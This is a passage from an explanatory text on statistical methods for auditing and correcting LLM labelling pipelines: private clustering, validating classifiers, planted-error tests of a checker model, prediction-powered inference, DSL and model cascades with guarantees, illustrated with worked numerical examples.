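| Low | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

The total ε is the sum of the allowances for the separate steps. Urania missed about 9 per cent of the topics even without noise, and 92 per cent at the strictest setting. Between the "very low" and "low" settings, the number of summaries fell by 11 per cent, but the share of topics recovered fell by 36 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noise systematically excludes certain kinds of chat, though they could not identify which kinds from their test.

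Despite this loss, the judge model preferred Urania's summaries even at the strictest setting. It compared two summaries of the same chat, so its preferences could not show that most topics were missing from the collection as a whole. When it scored the summaries separately, both pipelines averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so it was mostly choosing between two poor summaries.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private clustering algorithm. The noise added to each cluster's size has a standard deviation of about 1.4 chats, which is trivial for clusters that average about 150 chats in the simplified Clio. Accuracy suffers mainly because the topics have to be discovered privately. An analyst who already has a fixed list of topics could have a model assign each chat to one of them and publish the counts with the same noise, losing almost no accuracy. Like Urania's, the guarantee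 would still protect only single chats, so a person who had sent hundreds would be less well protected.

### Testing classifiers on public chats

OpenAI faced the same privacy problem in 2025, when it used models to classify ChatGPT messages by topic and purpose. It tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to OpenAI's models. A critical blog post, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that the test used 149 conversations. Agreement among the human annotators had a kappa of 0.46 for topics and only 0.13 for whether the user seemed satisfied.

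According to the post, 149 conversations are too few to validate the classification of millions of messages. The sample is too small to measure error rates for the less common categories, although the precision of a random sample depends on its own size rather than on the number of messages classified. If one conversation in ten belongs to a category, the sample contains about 15 examples, and a measured sensitivity of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. For user satisfaction, a larger sample would not have helped much, because the annotators hardly agreed on the right answers.

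Public chats may also differ from private ones. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A second public collection had many attempts to test a chatbot's limits. The mix of requests on Claude's website was significantly different, so a classifier's precision on WildChat may not hold for a company's users.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) shows how much the mix of test items can affect measured agreement. Its two authors labelled 300 WildChat conversations according to whether the user's task was completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed with each other on 62 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the first author's on 52 per cent and the second's on 39 per cent. But the sample contained equal numbers of conversations with each of the model's three labels, which were far from equally common in WildChat.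 Reweighting to the real mix raised the model's estimated agreement to 72 per cent with the first author and 81 per cent with the second, reversing which author it agreed with more.

The model also turned out to be mostly detecting whether a task was concrete enough to be completed. A conversation that consists only of "Hi", for example, has no task to complete. This is specification error, which reweighting the sample cannot correct.

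OpenAI had sorted messages into "Asking", "Doing" and "Expressing", where the last means that the user wants neither information nor a task done. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, applied the same categories to whole conversations and checked about 50 from each country. The classifier found 78 per cent of the conversations that a researcher had labelled "Expressing", but only 35 per cent of those it put in the category belonged there. The number of correct flags equals both the flagged total times precision and the true total times sensitivity, so

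flagged total / true total = sensitivity / precision = 0.78 / 0.35 = 2.2.

The classifier more than doubled the size of the "Expressing" category in the test sample, and the researchers sensibly treat their figure for it as an upper bound. A less careful analyst might have published the figure as an estimate because the classifier's overall kappa was described as "substantial".

### Facts that should reach the summary

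In a pipeline's last stage, a model often summarises what many documents have in common. If researchers know which facts each document contains, they can measure how many reach the summary. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, used 500 news articles and 500 conversations from an existing benchmark whose facts were already labelled. Each fact appeared in at least six documents on its topic. Five models received sets of two to ten documents and had to list the facts about a given subtopic. A judge model then compared the lists with the known facts.

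The models reported a smaller share of the relevant facts when given more documents. The share of listed items that matched no relevant fact barely changed for most models. It ranged from 20 to 45 per cent for news and from 52 to 75 per cent for conversations, depending on the model and the number of documents.

Belem and colleagues call all of these items hallucinations, but when they read more than 700 listed items themselves, they found that most errors were off-topic, repetitive or so general that they only restated the topic. They also counted partial matches as correct, and a different choice would have changed the results for conversations by about 30 per cent.

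In a further test, the models had to look for facts about subtopics that the documents did not discuss. They had instructions to reply that they had found nothing, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79 per cent of the time and GPT-4o up to 44 per cent. They did so more often when given more documents. In an analysis of consultation responses, a model that made this mistake could report a complaint that nobody had made.

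Belem and colleagues also asked the models for only the facts that appeared in more than one document, which requires simple counting. The models wrote shorter lists, but the share of incorrect items rose by 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. All five models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. Even so, a pipeline that needs to report how many documents mention something can avoid this source of error by having the model label each document separately and an ordinary program count the labels.

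### Errors planted to test a checker

Some pipelines use a second model to check the first one's work. If the checker reports no errors, the work may be good, or the checker may be bad at finding errors. Planting errors in the work can distinguish the two.

In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues describe using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check data extraction for a review of research and policy documents on health and urban planning. One of the researchers had extracted the data by hand. In autumn 2024, the team gave the model the data from ten documents, along with the documents themselves. It described the extraction as accurate and suggested minor changes, about a quarter of which were useful.

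The researchers then corrupted the data and asked again. Claude found two of 39 errors:

- It noticed one of ten wrong publication dates.
- It noticed one of four sentences inserted at random.
- It missed all seven wrong descriptions of a policy's objective.
- It missed every error created by swapping whole rows or columns.

The model cited page numbers as evidence that many of the corrupted entries were correct. Its original verdict that the extraction was accurate was therefore almost useless as evidence. If a checker has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each error, it has a 60 per cent chance of missing all the errors in a record that contains ten.

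The 5 per cent rate is imprecise because the test was small and swapping two columns creates many related errors at once. The researchers also used a deliberately simple method, with one prompt covering five documents and every item extracted from them, and a model that is now more than two years old. But many of the planted errors were obvious enough for a careful reader to spot quickly, so subtler natural mistakes might have been even harder for the model to find.

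A narrower checking task gave a very different result. Clio uses a model to remove clusters whose descriptions still contain private information. To test this checker, Tamkin and colleagues took harmless descriptions and subtly edited some of them to include fictional names, addresses or financial details. The model classified 98 per cent of 1,237 examples correctly. Each example was a short text with one question to answer, which probably explains much of the difference. The result suggests that a checker should examine one item at a time, with only the relevant source text, and that the analyst should plant errors in the format the checker will process in use.

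### Predicting how far an error will spread

Planted errors can also show how a mistake in one stage affects later stages. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, studied six ways of arranging agents to answer questions. In some, the agents worked in sequence, while in others they voted, debated or revised their answers after feedback. The researchers ran each arrangement twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error, and had a judge model score how much each agent's input and output had changed.

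Their method, called REPA, first estimates how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input. It then combines these responses by following the connections between the agents. With one type of error, the calculation is simple. Suppose the first agent passes on 80 per cent of an injected change to two others, which pass on 50 and 60 per cent of what they receive. A final agent gives each of their messages a weight of 0.4 and passes on 90 per cent of the combined change. The predicted change in the final answer is

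0.8 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) × 0.9 = 0.32

of the original one. REPA does the same with four types of error at once and allows one type to turn into another, so it uses matrices instead of single numbers.

Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on new questions and compared them with those of a direct regression, which predicted the final change from the injected one and ignored the steps between. The rank correlation in the table measures how well each method ordered the experimental conditions by the size of the error's effect. The average miss is the mean absolute difference between predicted and measured changes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

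| | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Qwen3.5, 122 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, REPA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation, direct regression | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Average miss, REPA | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Average miss, direct regression | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

REPA was much better at predicting the order but only slightly better at predicting the size. In a wider test on ten subjects, the average prediction error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. The method could therefore help an overseer decide which stage to repair first, but it is not accurate enough to calculate a margin of error for a published total.

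The measurements are also uncertain because the same kind of model-based scoring measured both the injected change and the final change. A consistent mistake by the judge could make the predictions look better than they were. Yu and colleagues later compared candidate judges with two stronger models and found good agreement on factual errors, but they state that this check does not validate the scores used in the predictions.

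REPA also predicts no change when nobody injects an error. It models how an existing error spreads but omits the new mistakes each agent makes on its own. An estimate of a pipeline's total error must include both.

Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when every agent that used the shared input received the same injected false information, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. In a document pipeline, a faulty text converter or a wrong definition in a shared prompt resembles the first case.

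### When the test material is too easy

If artificial documents are easier to label than real ones, the error rates measured on them will be too low, and a correction based on those rates will be wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 documents, the Rogan-Gladen correction turned a flagged share of 7.08 per cent into the true 4.7 because it used the model's real sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.97. If a test on artificial documents had given 0.98 and 0.99 instead, the correction would have produced

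(0.0708 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.99 − 1) = 6.3 per cent,

which removes only about a third of the error. If the test had overstated the sensitivity but got the specificity right, the result would have been 4.3 per cent, much closer to the truth. When cases are rare, it matters more that the artificial non-cases are realistic than that the artificial cases are.

An analyst can make the test more realistic by planting artificial cases among the real documents and running the whole pipeline. In the same example, planting 1,000 cases should raise the reported total by about 882, because the model returns an answer for 98 per cent of documents and recognises 90 per cent of the cases among them. Nobody has to read the private documents to measure this. But this test cannot detect documents missing from the collection or measure false alarms.

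To measure false alarms, an analyst has to plant non-cases that resemble those in the real collection. These are hard to write because the analyst has to guess what will mislead the model. Yue and Vance found false alarms in real comments caused by the word "you", but few people would have thought to plant friendly comments containing it. Organisations that are allowed to read their own material, such as government departments with consultation responses, can look for such problems in the real data.

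## Correcting totals with a random sample checked by people

An organisation that is allowed to read its own documents can measure the model's errors on them directly. People label a random sample, called an audit sample, and the analyst calculates the average difference between the model's labels and theirs, model minus human. Multiplying this average by the number of documents in the collection and subtracting the result from the model's total gives a corrected total. The analyst doesn't have to guess the model's sensitivity and specificity or borrow them from another collection.

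### The plain correction

In the example of 100,000 documents, the model labelled 94,080 and flagged 7.08 per cent of them, although only 4.7 per cent were cases. Suppose people check a random 1,000 of the 94,080 and find 52 cases, where the model had flagged 75. The model overcounted by 23 in the sample, or 2.3 percentage points, so the corrected share is 7.08 − 2.3, or about 4.8 per cent.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current name, PPI for short. Write *f* for the model's label (1 for a case, 0 otherwise) and *Y* for the human one. With *N* documents in total and *n* of them checked,

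estimate = (average of *f* over all *N*) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* checked).

For an average, the correction is the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other results.

The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the model is. Over all the random samples the analyst might have drawn, the average of *f* in the sample equals the average of *f* in the whole collection, so the two cancel and leave the average of *Y*. If the model flagged every document, for example, the estimate would be 100 − (100 − 5.2) = 5.2 per cent, the share that people found in the sample. A useless model either makes the estimate less precise or adds nothing to it.

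The argument holds only if the analyst chooses the model and prompt without using the checked labels, so prompt development needs a separate set of labelled documents. If the analyst rewrites the prompt until the model's labels match the 1,000 human labels, the gap between the two will be smaller on those documents than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

The 95 per cent interval is

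estimate ± 1.96 × √[σ²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*],

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The second term is tiny here because *N* is so large. For the first, the model wrongly flags 2.86 per cent of the documents (a gap of +1) and misses a case in 0.47 per cent (a gap of −1). The average gap is 0.0239, and the variance is 0.0286 + 0.0047 − 0.0239² = 0.0327. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0327/1,000), or 1.1 points.

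If the analyst ignored the model and reported only what people found in the sample, the variance would be 0.047 × 0.953 = 0.0447 and the margin would be 1.3 points. So the model's 94,080 labels narrow the margin only slightly. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the plain correction would have a margin of 1.4 points, and the analyst would get a smaller margin by using the sample alone.

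### Tuning the correction

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, removed this weakness by adding a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the model:

estimate = (average of *Y* over the *n* checked) + λ × [(average of *f* over all *N*) − (average of *f* over the *n* checked)].

Setting λ to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives the plain correction. The term in square brackets averages zero over repeated samples, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

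When *N* is much larger than *n*, the variance is smallest if λ equals the covariance of *f* and *Y* divided by the variance of *f*. For yes-or-no labels, this is the share of cases among flagged documents minus the share among unflagged ones. In the example, 59.6 per cent of flagged documents and 0.5 per cent of unflagged ones are cases, so λ is 0.59.

The sample of 1,000 contained 75 flagged documents, about four more than its proportional share of 71. The plain correction treats every extra flagged document as a case and removes four. Only about six in ten are cases, so the tuned version removes two or three, which gives 5.2 − 0.59 × 0.42 = 4.95 per cent.

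The remaining variance is the variance of the human labels multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. Here ρ is 0.72, which gives a margin of 0.9 points. An analyst without the model would need about 2,100 human labels to match that. The *PPI++* paper concludes that tuning is essentially never worse than either the plain correction or human labels alone. With small samples it can be worse, because the analyst has to estimate λ from the same checked documents.

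### Why rare properties gain little

Correcting a total with the model's labels helps only to the extent that those labels predict the human labels, which they do poorly for rare properties. If 0.5 per cent of documents were cases and the model had the same sensitivity and specificity, only 13 per cent of the documents it flagged would be cases. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 5 cases and 30 false alarms. The plain correction would then be far worse than ignoring the model, because chance variation in the number of false alarms would obscure the few real cases.

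The table gives margins in percentage points for 1,000 checked documents, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97.

| True share | Human labels alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction | Tuned, checking more flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | ±2.8 | ±1.4 | ±1.4 | ±1.4 |
| 4.7% | ±1.3 | ±1.1 | ±0.9 | ±0.6 |
| 0.5% | ±0.44 | ±1.06 | ±0.41 | ±0.21 |

The model's labels halve the margin of error for the common property. For the rare property, tuning only keeps the labels from making the estimate worse, and the analyst gains much more by changing which documents people check.

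### Checking more of the flagged documents

Reading an unflagged document usually teaches the analyst very little, because most are not cases, whereas a flagged document could easily turn out either way. In the 4.7 per cent example, the best split of 1,000 checks is about 345 flagged documents and 655 unflagged ones. A purely random sample would include only 71 flagged documents.

The analyst then has to undo the imbalance. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with the known probability that each document had of being checked. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the corrected label for a document as

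*g* + (*S*/π) × (*Y* − *g*),

where *g* is a prediction of the human label, π is the probability of being checked, and *S* is 1 if people checked the document and 0 if they did not. Since *S* equals π on average, the corrected label equals *Y* on average, whatever *g* is. Every π must be above zero, because no amount of weighting can make up for a group of documents that nobody could have checked.

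The simplest choice for *g* is the model's own label. Each checked flagged document then stands for 6,659/345 = 19.3 documents, and each checked unflagged one for 87,421/655 = 133.5. Suppose the checkers find 139 false alarms among the flagged documents and 3 missed cases among the unflagged ones. The corrected total is

6,659 − 139 × 19.3 + 3 × 133.5 = 4,377,

or 4.7 per cent, close to the true 4,410.

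An analyst using DSL normally improves the prediction by training a small statistical model on the checked documents. The model predicts the human label from the LLM's label and other facts, such as the source or date. To keep a document's human label from influencing its own prediction, the analyst divides the checked documents into batches and predicts the labels in each batch with a model trained on the others. The analyst can also use the corrected labels in a regression to estimate a corrected trend or difference between groups. Because DSL corrects individual labels, it does not assume that error rates are the same everywhere. That assumption made the standard correction fail for Claude Haiku's false rise in toxicity.

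Targeting carries its own risk because the checkers will find only about three missed cases on average, and each one adds 133.5 to the total. In about 4 per cent of such audits they would find none. The estimate would then include no missed cases, and its interval would be too narrow because the unflagged documents would appear to contain no variation.

### When people find no errors

An audit can find no errors even when some documents are wrong. If a share *e* of all documents is wrong, the chance that *n* random documents contain no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For *n* = 300, this falls to 5 per cent when *e* is 0.99 per cent. So 300 checked documents without an error show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, the limit is close to 3/*n*. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires 3,000 checked documents without an error, and a single error among 300 raises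 the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

Whether 1 per cent is small depends on the total. Suppose people read 300 of the 87,421 unflagged documents and find no missed cases. Up to 1 per cent of the unflagged documents, or about 870, could still be cases, compared with the 3,969 that the model found. The model's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 82 per cent.

### Tests of 21 combinations

Baumann and colleagues found that model labels led to wrong conclusions in about a third of hypothesis tests, and they also tried to prevent these errors with human labels. They compared three ways of choosing texts for people to label: at random, by taking those on which the model stated the lowest confidence, or with a program that learned to predict the model's errors. The human labels were then used alone, substituted for the model's labels on the checked texts, or used to correct the result. For the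 two uses that also involve model labels, they tried choosing the model at random, always using GPT-4o, and picking the model that did best on the checked texts, for a total of 21 combinations.

Substituting human labels without further correction hardly helped. It produced false differences between groups in 30 to 40 per cent of the tests where no difference existed, whereas using 100 human labels alone did so in about 10 per cent. Substitution has little effect because it leaves most labels unchanged. In the running example, replacing the labels of 1,000 documents would leave the other 93,080 as they were and lower the flagged share only from 7.08 to 7.05 per cent.

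The corrections reduced false differences to the intended rate, but they also made the analysis miss real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Analyses that used only human labels also missed real differences, and even with 1,000 labels, about 20 per cent of their conclusions were wrong. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend using human labels alone when a false discovery would do the most damage.

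Part of this result comes from the scoring, which compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels for the whole dataset of up to 10,000 texts. Suppose the true shares in two equal groups are 10 and 6 per cent. With 10,000 texts, the difference would almost certainly be statistically significant, but a perfectly labelled sample of 1,000 would fail to show a significant difference about a third of the time. A valid interval based on few human labels is wide, with or without a model. A wide interval is not an error for someone who publishes a total with its margin, though it may be too wide to be useful.

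### Letting the model's confidence guide the sample

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues combined targeted sampling with tuning in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024). They asked GPT-4o to label each text and state the probability that its label was right. As human labels came in, a program learned to predict the model's errors from its stated confidence. The method then sampled each text with a probability proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, so people read more of the texts the model had probably got wrong.

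They tested this on five quantities, using 500 human labels for each. The gain in the table is the increase in effective sample size, so a gain of 30 per cent means 500 human labels gave the precision expected from 650. The intervals were designed to contain the full-data answer 90 per cent of the time.

| Quantity | Gain, targeted and tuned | Gain, uniform sample and plain correction | Interval hit rate, model labels alone |
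|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between wording and stance on global warming | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% | 90% |

Both corrections had hit rates of about 90 per cent or more. For the politeness questions, the plain correction was less precise than human labels alone, as the formula predicts when a model is not accurate enough. The global-warming result shows again that better agreement with people does not guarantee a better estimate. GPT-4o agreed with people more on that task than on the others, with a kappa of 0.57, yet its labels alone gave an effect in the wrong direction.

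The two methods differ in both sampling and tuning, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from choosing the texts well. For the two shares, which most resemble a published total, the full method's gain was only 3 to 9 percentage points larger than the plain method's. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that targeted sampling can do worse than uniform sampling if the stated confidence is misleading. The interval would then be wider, though still valid in large samples.

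### When unbiased estimates come with bad intervals

Yue and Vance built Threadsafe, a method for estimating trends in online discussions. It is more likely to select a comment for human checking if the comment strongly influences the trend and its label is hard to predict. People first label a pilot sample that uses a tenth of the budget. They label the rest in four waves, and after each wave the program relearns which labels are hard to predict. At least a tenth of every wave is chosen uniformly at random, which limits the damage if the program's predictions are confidently wrong.

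They tested it on datasets that people had already labelled in full, simulating 500 audits for each design and budget across 55 combinations of labeller and dataset. The hit rates below are for trends, with 250 checked comments and a target of 95 per cent.

| Method | Average hit rate | Lowest hit rate | Width of Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's, 1,000–8,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
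| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | 1 |
| Active inference (the basis of confidence-driven sampling) | 94.4% | 85% | 0.81 |
| DSL, uniform sample | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Human labels alone, uniform sample | 90.3% | 59% | 0.51 |
| PPI++, uniform sample | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |

The lowest hit rate for human labels alone was almost as bad as for PPI++, so the model's labels were not the main cause of the failures. Most of the PPI++ failures were in estimating the link between toxicity and discussion length. Comments in short discussions have the most influence on that link, and a uniform sample of 250 contains only a handful of toxic ones. The estimate is right on average, but it depends on whether those few are drawn, and the usual interval assumes a symmetrical bell curve. An ordinary share is less exposed to this problem because every document has the same influence, but if the category is rare,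 the estimate still depends on a handful of cases.

Another common remedy is to use a checked sample to convert the model's scores into realistic probabilities, and then add up the probabilities. This failed almost completely for trends, with a hit rate of 21 per cent with 250 labels and 5 per cent with 8,000. The conversion makes the probabilities right on average across the whole collection but does not remove errors that vary with position in the discussion. The hit rate fell with more labels because they only narrowed the interval around the wrong answer.

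Threadsafe kept its hit rate even when Yue and Vance built labellers to mislead it. One of these knew the human labels and gave the opposite answer deeper in the discussions. The developers chose Threadsafe's settings on some of the same datasets, but 28 of the 55 combinations involved classifiers they had not used in development.

Precise estimates still required many human labels. For the trend in toxicity with reply depth, which was −0.12 percentage points per level in the human labels, the typical margin was 1.34 points with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93 points, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall from no trend.

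### Keeping the model's probabilities

Most pipelines store only the model's final label, so they lose the information that a text was borderline. Wang and Li tested whether keeping that information improves a correction. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category for news sentences that might state opinions, online comments that might be hateful, and reports of protests. They then ran the same regressions with the probabilities and with only the most likely category.

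Probabilities gave a smaller error in all nine combinations of model and dataset with human correction, but in only five without it. The typical error fell by 3.4 to 20.8 per cent with a PPI-style correction and by 0.6 to 4.1 per cent with a DSL-style one. The gain is smaller with DSL because it already uses human labels to set how much weight the model's output gets.

With final labels only, the PPI-style correction did slightly worse than human labels alone for all three models on both the hate-speech and the protest data. DSL with probabilities did better than human labels alone in every case.

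On the hate-speech and protest data, the uncorrected probabilities came closer than the DSL-corrected ones to the answer from the full set of human labels in five of six cases. With budgets of only 300 and 450 human labels, the correction added more error through variance than it removed by reducing a modest bias. But an analyst without human labels cannot know that the bias is modest. On the news sentences, correction reduced the error of Qwen's probabilities from 16.8 points to 11.3.

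### The conditions for valid use

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) set out when economists may rely on model outputs. They treat the model as a black box so that their conditions will still apply to future models, and they distinguish between two uses.

A prediction problem uses text to predict something else, such as stock returns from news headlines. The test documents must not have been in the model's training data, because otherwise the model may be recalling the outcome instead of predicting it. Prompting the model to ignore what happened after a certain date does not reliably prevent this. The researchers recommend using a model with published, fixed weights and testing it on documents that appeared after its release.

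Most document pipelines address estimation problems, in which the model measures something a person could have measured by reading, and the researcher calculates a result from those measurements. Ludwig and colleagues prove that using the model's labels uncorrected is safe for every possible question only if the labels match the human measurement exactly, because even a few errors can be concentrated in one group. Researchers can instead have people label a random validation sample and use it to correct the result. For a regression, they use the sample to estimate the slope of the model's errors on the explanatory variable, then subtract it from the slope based on model labels.

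They tested the correction on descriptions of 10,000 bills in the US Congress, which trained people had sorted by policy area. In each simulation they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased, and their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. In every setting, the estimates were more precise on average than those from human labels alone. The results were similar with 125 labels. They probably differ from the politeness and hate-speech results because of the task, since a bill's policy area may be easier for models to recognise. But 125 to 250 labels are not always enough. In the running example, 250 checked documents would leave a margin of 1.8 points around a share of 4.7 per cent, even with tuning.

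Correction also makes it harder to get a convenient result by choosing a particular model or prompt, because the corrected results all estimate the answer that people would have given. These estimates still vary by chance, so a researcher can try many prompts and publish the estimate they like best.

Before using any statistics, the researcher must be able to name a labelling procedure they would trust if time and money were unlimited. If no such procedure exists, the sample cannot provide correct labels to compare with the model's. Ludwig and colleagues consider defining the concept as whatever a particular model outputs. This makes the labels correct by definition, but it also means that a new model changes the concept. If 60 per cent of models and prompts then give a positive relationship and 40 per cent a negative one, it is hard to say what anyone has learned.

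### Errors that the audit cannot reach

Neither an audit of labelled documents nor the Rogan-Gladen correction covers the documents that the model never labelled. The model returned nothing for 1,920 documents. People could read a random 100 of these with little effort, which would reduce the uncertainty that the missing labels add to the total to about 0.1 points. The 4,000 documents that never entered the collection can't be checked unless someone finds them.

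The corrected total also depends on the checkers' accuracy, because it estimates what they would have reported if they had read everything. If they wrongly counted 1 per cent of non-cases as cases, the total would be about 1 point too high. This bias is as large as the margin of error, but the interval would not reflect it. Gligorić and colleagues point out that paid annotators may use LLMs, in which case the human labels could share the model's mistakes and hide them.

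Disagreement between raters is easier to handle than a shared mistake, because it mostly makes the estimate less precise. In the Threadsafe simulations, using one rater per comment made intervals 1.53 times as wide as fixed majority labels did, and using the majority of three raters made them 1.16 times as wide. Asking two more people only when the first three disagreed reduced the ratio to 1.07, with an average of 3.6 raters per comment. The interval has to include the variation between raters. When Yue and Vance left it out, the hit rate fell as low as 78 per cent.

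An audit of labels also does not detect errors from later stages. If the pipeline then merges two topics that should have stayed apart, the published count will be wrong even if the audit corrected the labels perfectly. The analyst can avoid this by auditing the pipeline's final output. The checkers read each sampled document and decide whether it belongs under the published heading, and *f* records whether the published count included it. The same formula then corrects labelling and merging errors together. This works for any figure that is a sum over documents, but not for a written summary of what respondents think.

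A correction also stops being valid when the model changes. Suppose the provider updates the model after the audit and its specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.95. On a similar collection, the flagged share would rise to 9.0 per cent, and subtracting the old gap of 2.4 points would give 6.6 per cent instead of 4.7. That error of 1.9 points is larger than the old margin of 1.1 points. Changes in the texts can cause similar errors even if the model stays the same. Each new run therefore needs at least a small audit.

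Finally, someone must be allowed to read the sample. The precision of an audit depends on the number of documents checked and hardly at all on the size of the collection, so a small authorised team could audit a million private chats by reading 1,000 of them. Where even that is forbidden, chats volunteered by users cannot replace the random sample, because each user's probability of volunteering is unknown and people with something sensitive to hide are the least likely to volunteer. An analyst could instead have a stronger model label the random sample, but the corrected total would then estimate the total that model would produce if it labelled the whole collection, including its mistakes.

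## Guarantees measured against a stronger model

Database researchers have built systems that use a strong model in place of human checkers. A cheaper model labels most of the documents and the strong model labels the rest. These systems guarantee that the result will closely match what the strong model would have produced alone. The guarantee does not cover the strong model's own mistakes, so an overseer would be wrong to treat it as a limit on the pipeline's total error. Some systems also often fail to meet the guarantee.

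### How a cascade works

Researchers call the expensive model the oracle, the cheap one the proxy, and the combination a model cascade. Suppose an analyst wants to find the complaints among 100,000 documents.

1. The proxy reads every document and gives it a score from 0 to 1, usually the probability it assigned to the answer "True".
2. The system sends a sample of documents to the oracle and treats the oracle's answers as correct.
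3. From this sample, the system chooses two thresholds. It counts documents that score above the upper one as complaints and rejects those below the lower one.
4. The oracle labels the documents in between.

If 60,000 documents fall below the lower threshold and 10,000 above the upper one, the oracle has to label only the 30,000 in between and any documents sampled from outside that range.

The user sets a target for precision (γ_P), a target for recall (γ_R) and a failure probability (δ). The system then promises that

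P(precision ≥ γ_P and recall ≥ γ_R) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability comes from the random choice of sample. If δ is 0.05, up to five runs in 100 may miss a target, and the guarantee does not limit by how much.

The recall and precision targets both matter for a published total, because the count depends on the ratio of recall to precision. If both are at least 0.95, the cascade's count is between 0.95 and 1.05 times the oracle's. With only a recall target, the count could be far too high, because a system that returns every document has perfect recall.

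### Why the sample needs a safety margin

A threshold can look good in a sample by luck. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, describe a simple safeguard. If *n* sampled documents lie above a threshold, the system accepts the threshold only if their precision is at least

γ_P + √[ln(1/α) / (2*n*)],

where α is the highest acceptable chance of passing a threshold that misses the target. For a target of 0.90, 200 sampled documents and an α of 0.05, the margin is 0.087, so the sample must show a precision of 98.7 per cent.

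But a system that tries 50 thresholds has 50 chances to accept a bad one by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, it has to set α to 0.001 for each threshold, which raises the margin to 0.131. No threshold can then pass, even if the oracle confirms all 200 documents. Much of the later research tries to provide the same protection with fewer oracle labels.

### SUPG, LOTUS and BARGAIN

Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, developed SUPG, a method for searches such as finding hummingbirds in nine months of video, where fewer than one frame in 1,000 showed a bird. Earlier systems left no margin for sampling error, and when asked for 90 per cent precision, they delivered less than 65 per cent in over half of runs. SUPG adds a margin and samples high-scoring frames more heavily, since a uniform sample would contain hardly any birds.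 The user sets a budget of oracle calls and a target for either precision or recall, and SUPG tries to maximize the other measure, which it improved by up to 30 times in tests.

The biologists who wanted the hummingbirds asked for 90 per cent recall and hoped for precision above 20 per cent. Those targets are reasonable for a search, but at 90 per cent recall and 20 per cent precision, the search would return 4.5 times as many frames as actually contain birds. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) describes correcting this by running the oracle on every returned frame and discarding those it rejects. The count of remaining frames would then be between 90 and 100 per cent of the oracle's count, but this requires more oracle calls.

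LOTUS, presented in *Semantic Operators* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2024), extends the idea to whole pipelines, which an analyst builds from operations described in plain language. A filter keeps documents that meet a condition, a join matches items from two lists, and a group-by discovers topics and sorts documents into them. Other operations rank, extract or summarise. Each operation has a "gold algorithm", an expensive reference procedure that defines the correct output. For a filter, the gold algorithm runs the oracle on every document. LOTUS replaces some gold algorithms with cascades and guarantees results close to theirs. For filters and joins, the guarantee allows a failure probability of δ/2 for precision and δ/2 for recall.

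The largest saving came from matching 250 medical articles with about 24,000 possible drug reactions. Checking every pair would have taken 6.1 million model calls, and LOTUS used fewer than 6,000. The full comparison was too expensive to run, so this experiment could not show how closely LOTUS's results agreed with it.

SUPG and LOTUS calculate their margins with a normal approximation, which can fail in small samples. Zeighami and colleagues found cases where SUPG missed its target in more than 75 per cent of runs, although the user had allowed a failure rate of only 10 per cent. Their method, BARGAIN, tests thresholds from the highest score downwards and stops at the first failure. It can end on a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one, so it has to guard against one mistake instead of 50. Its test also needs a smaller margin when the sampled answers vary little, as they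 do when precision is high.

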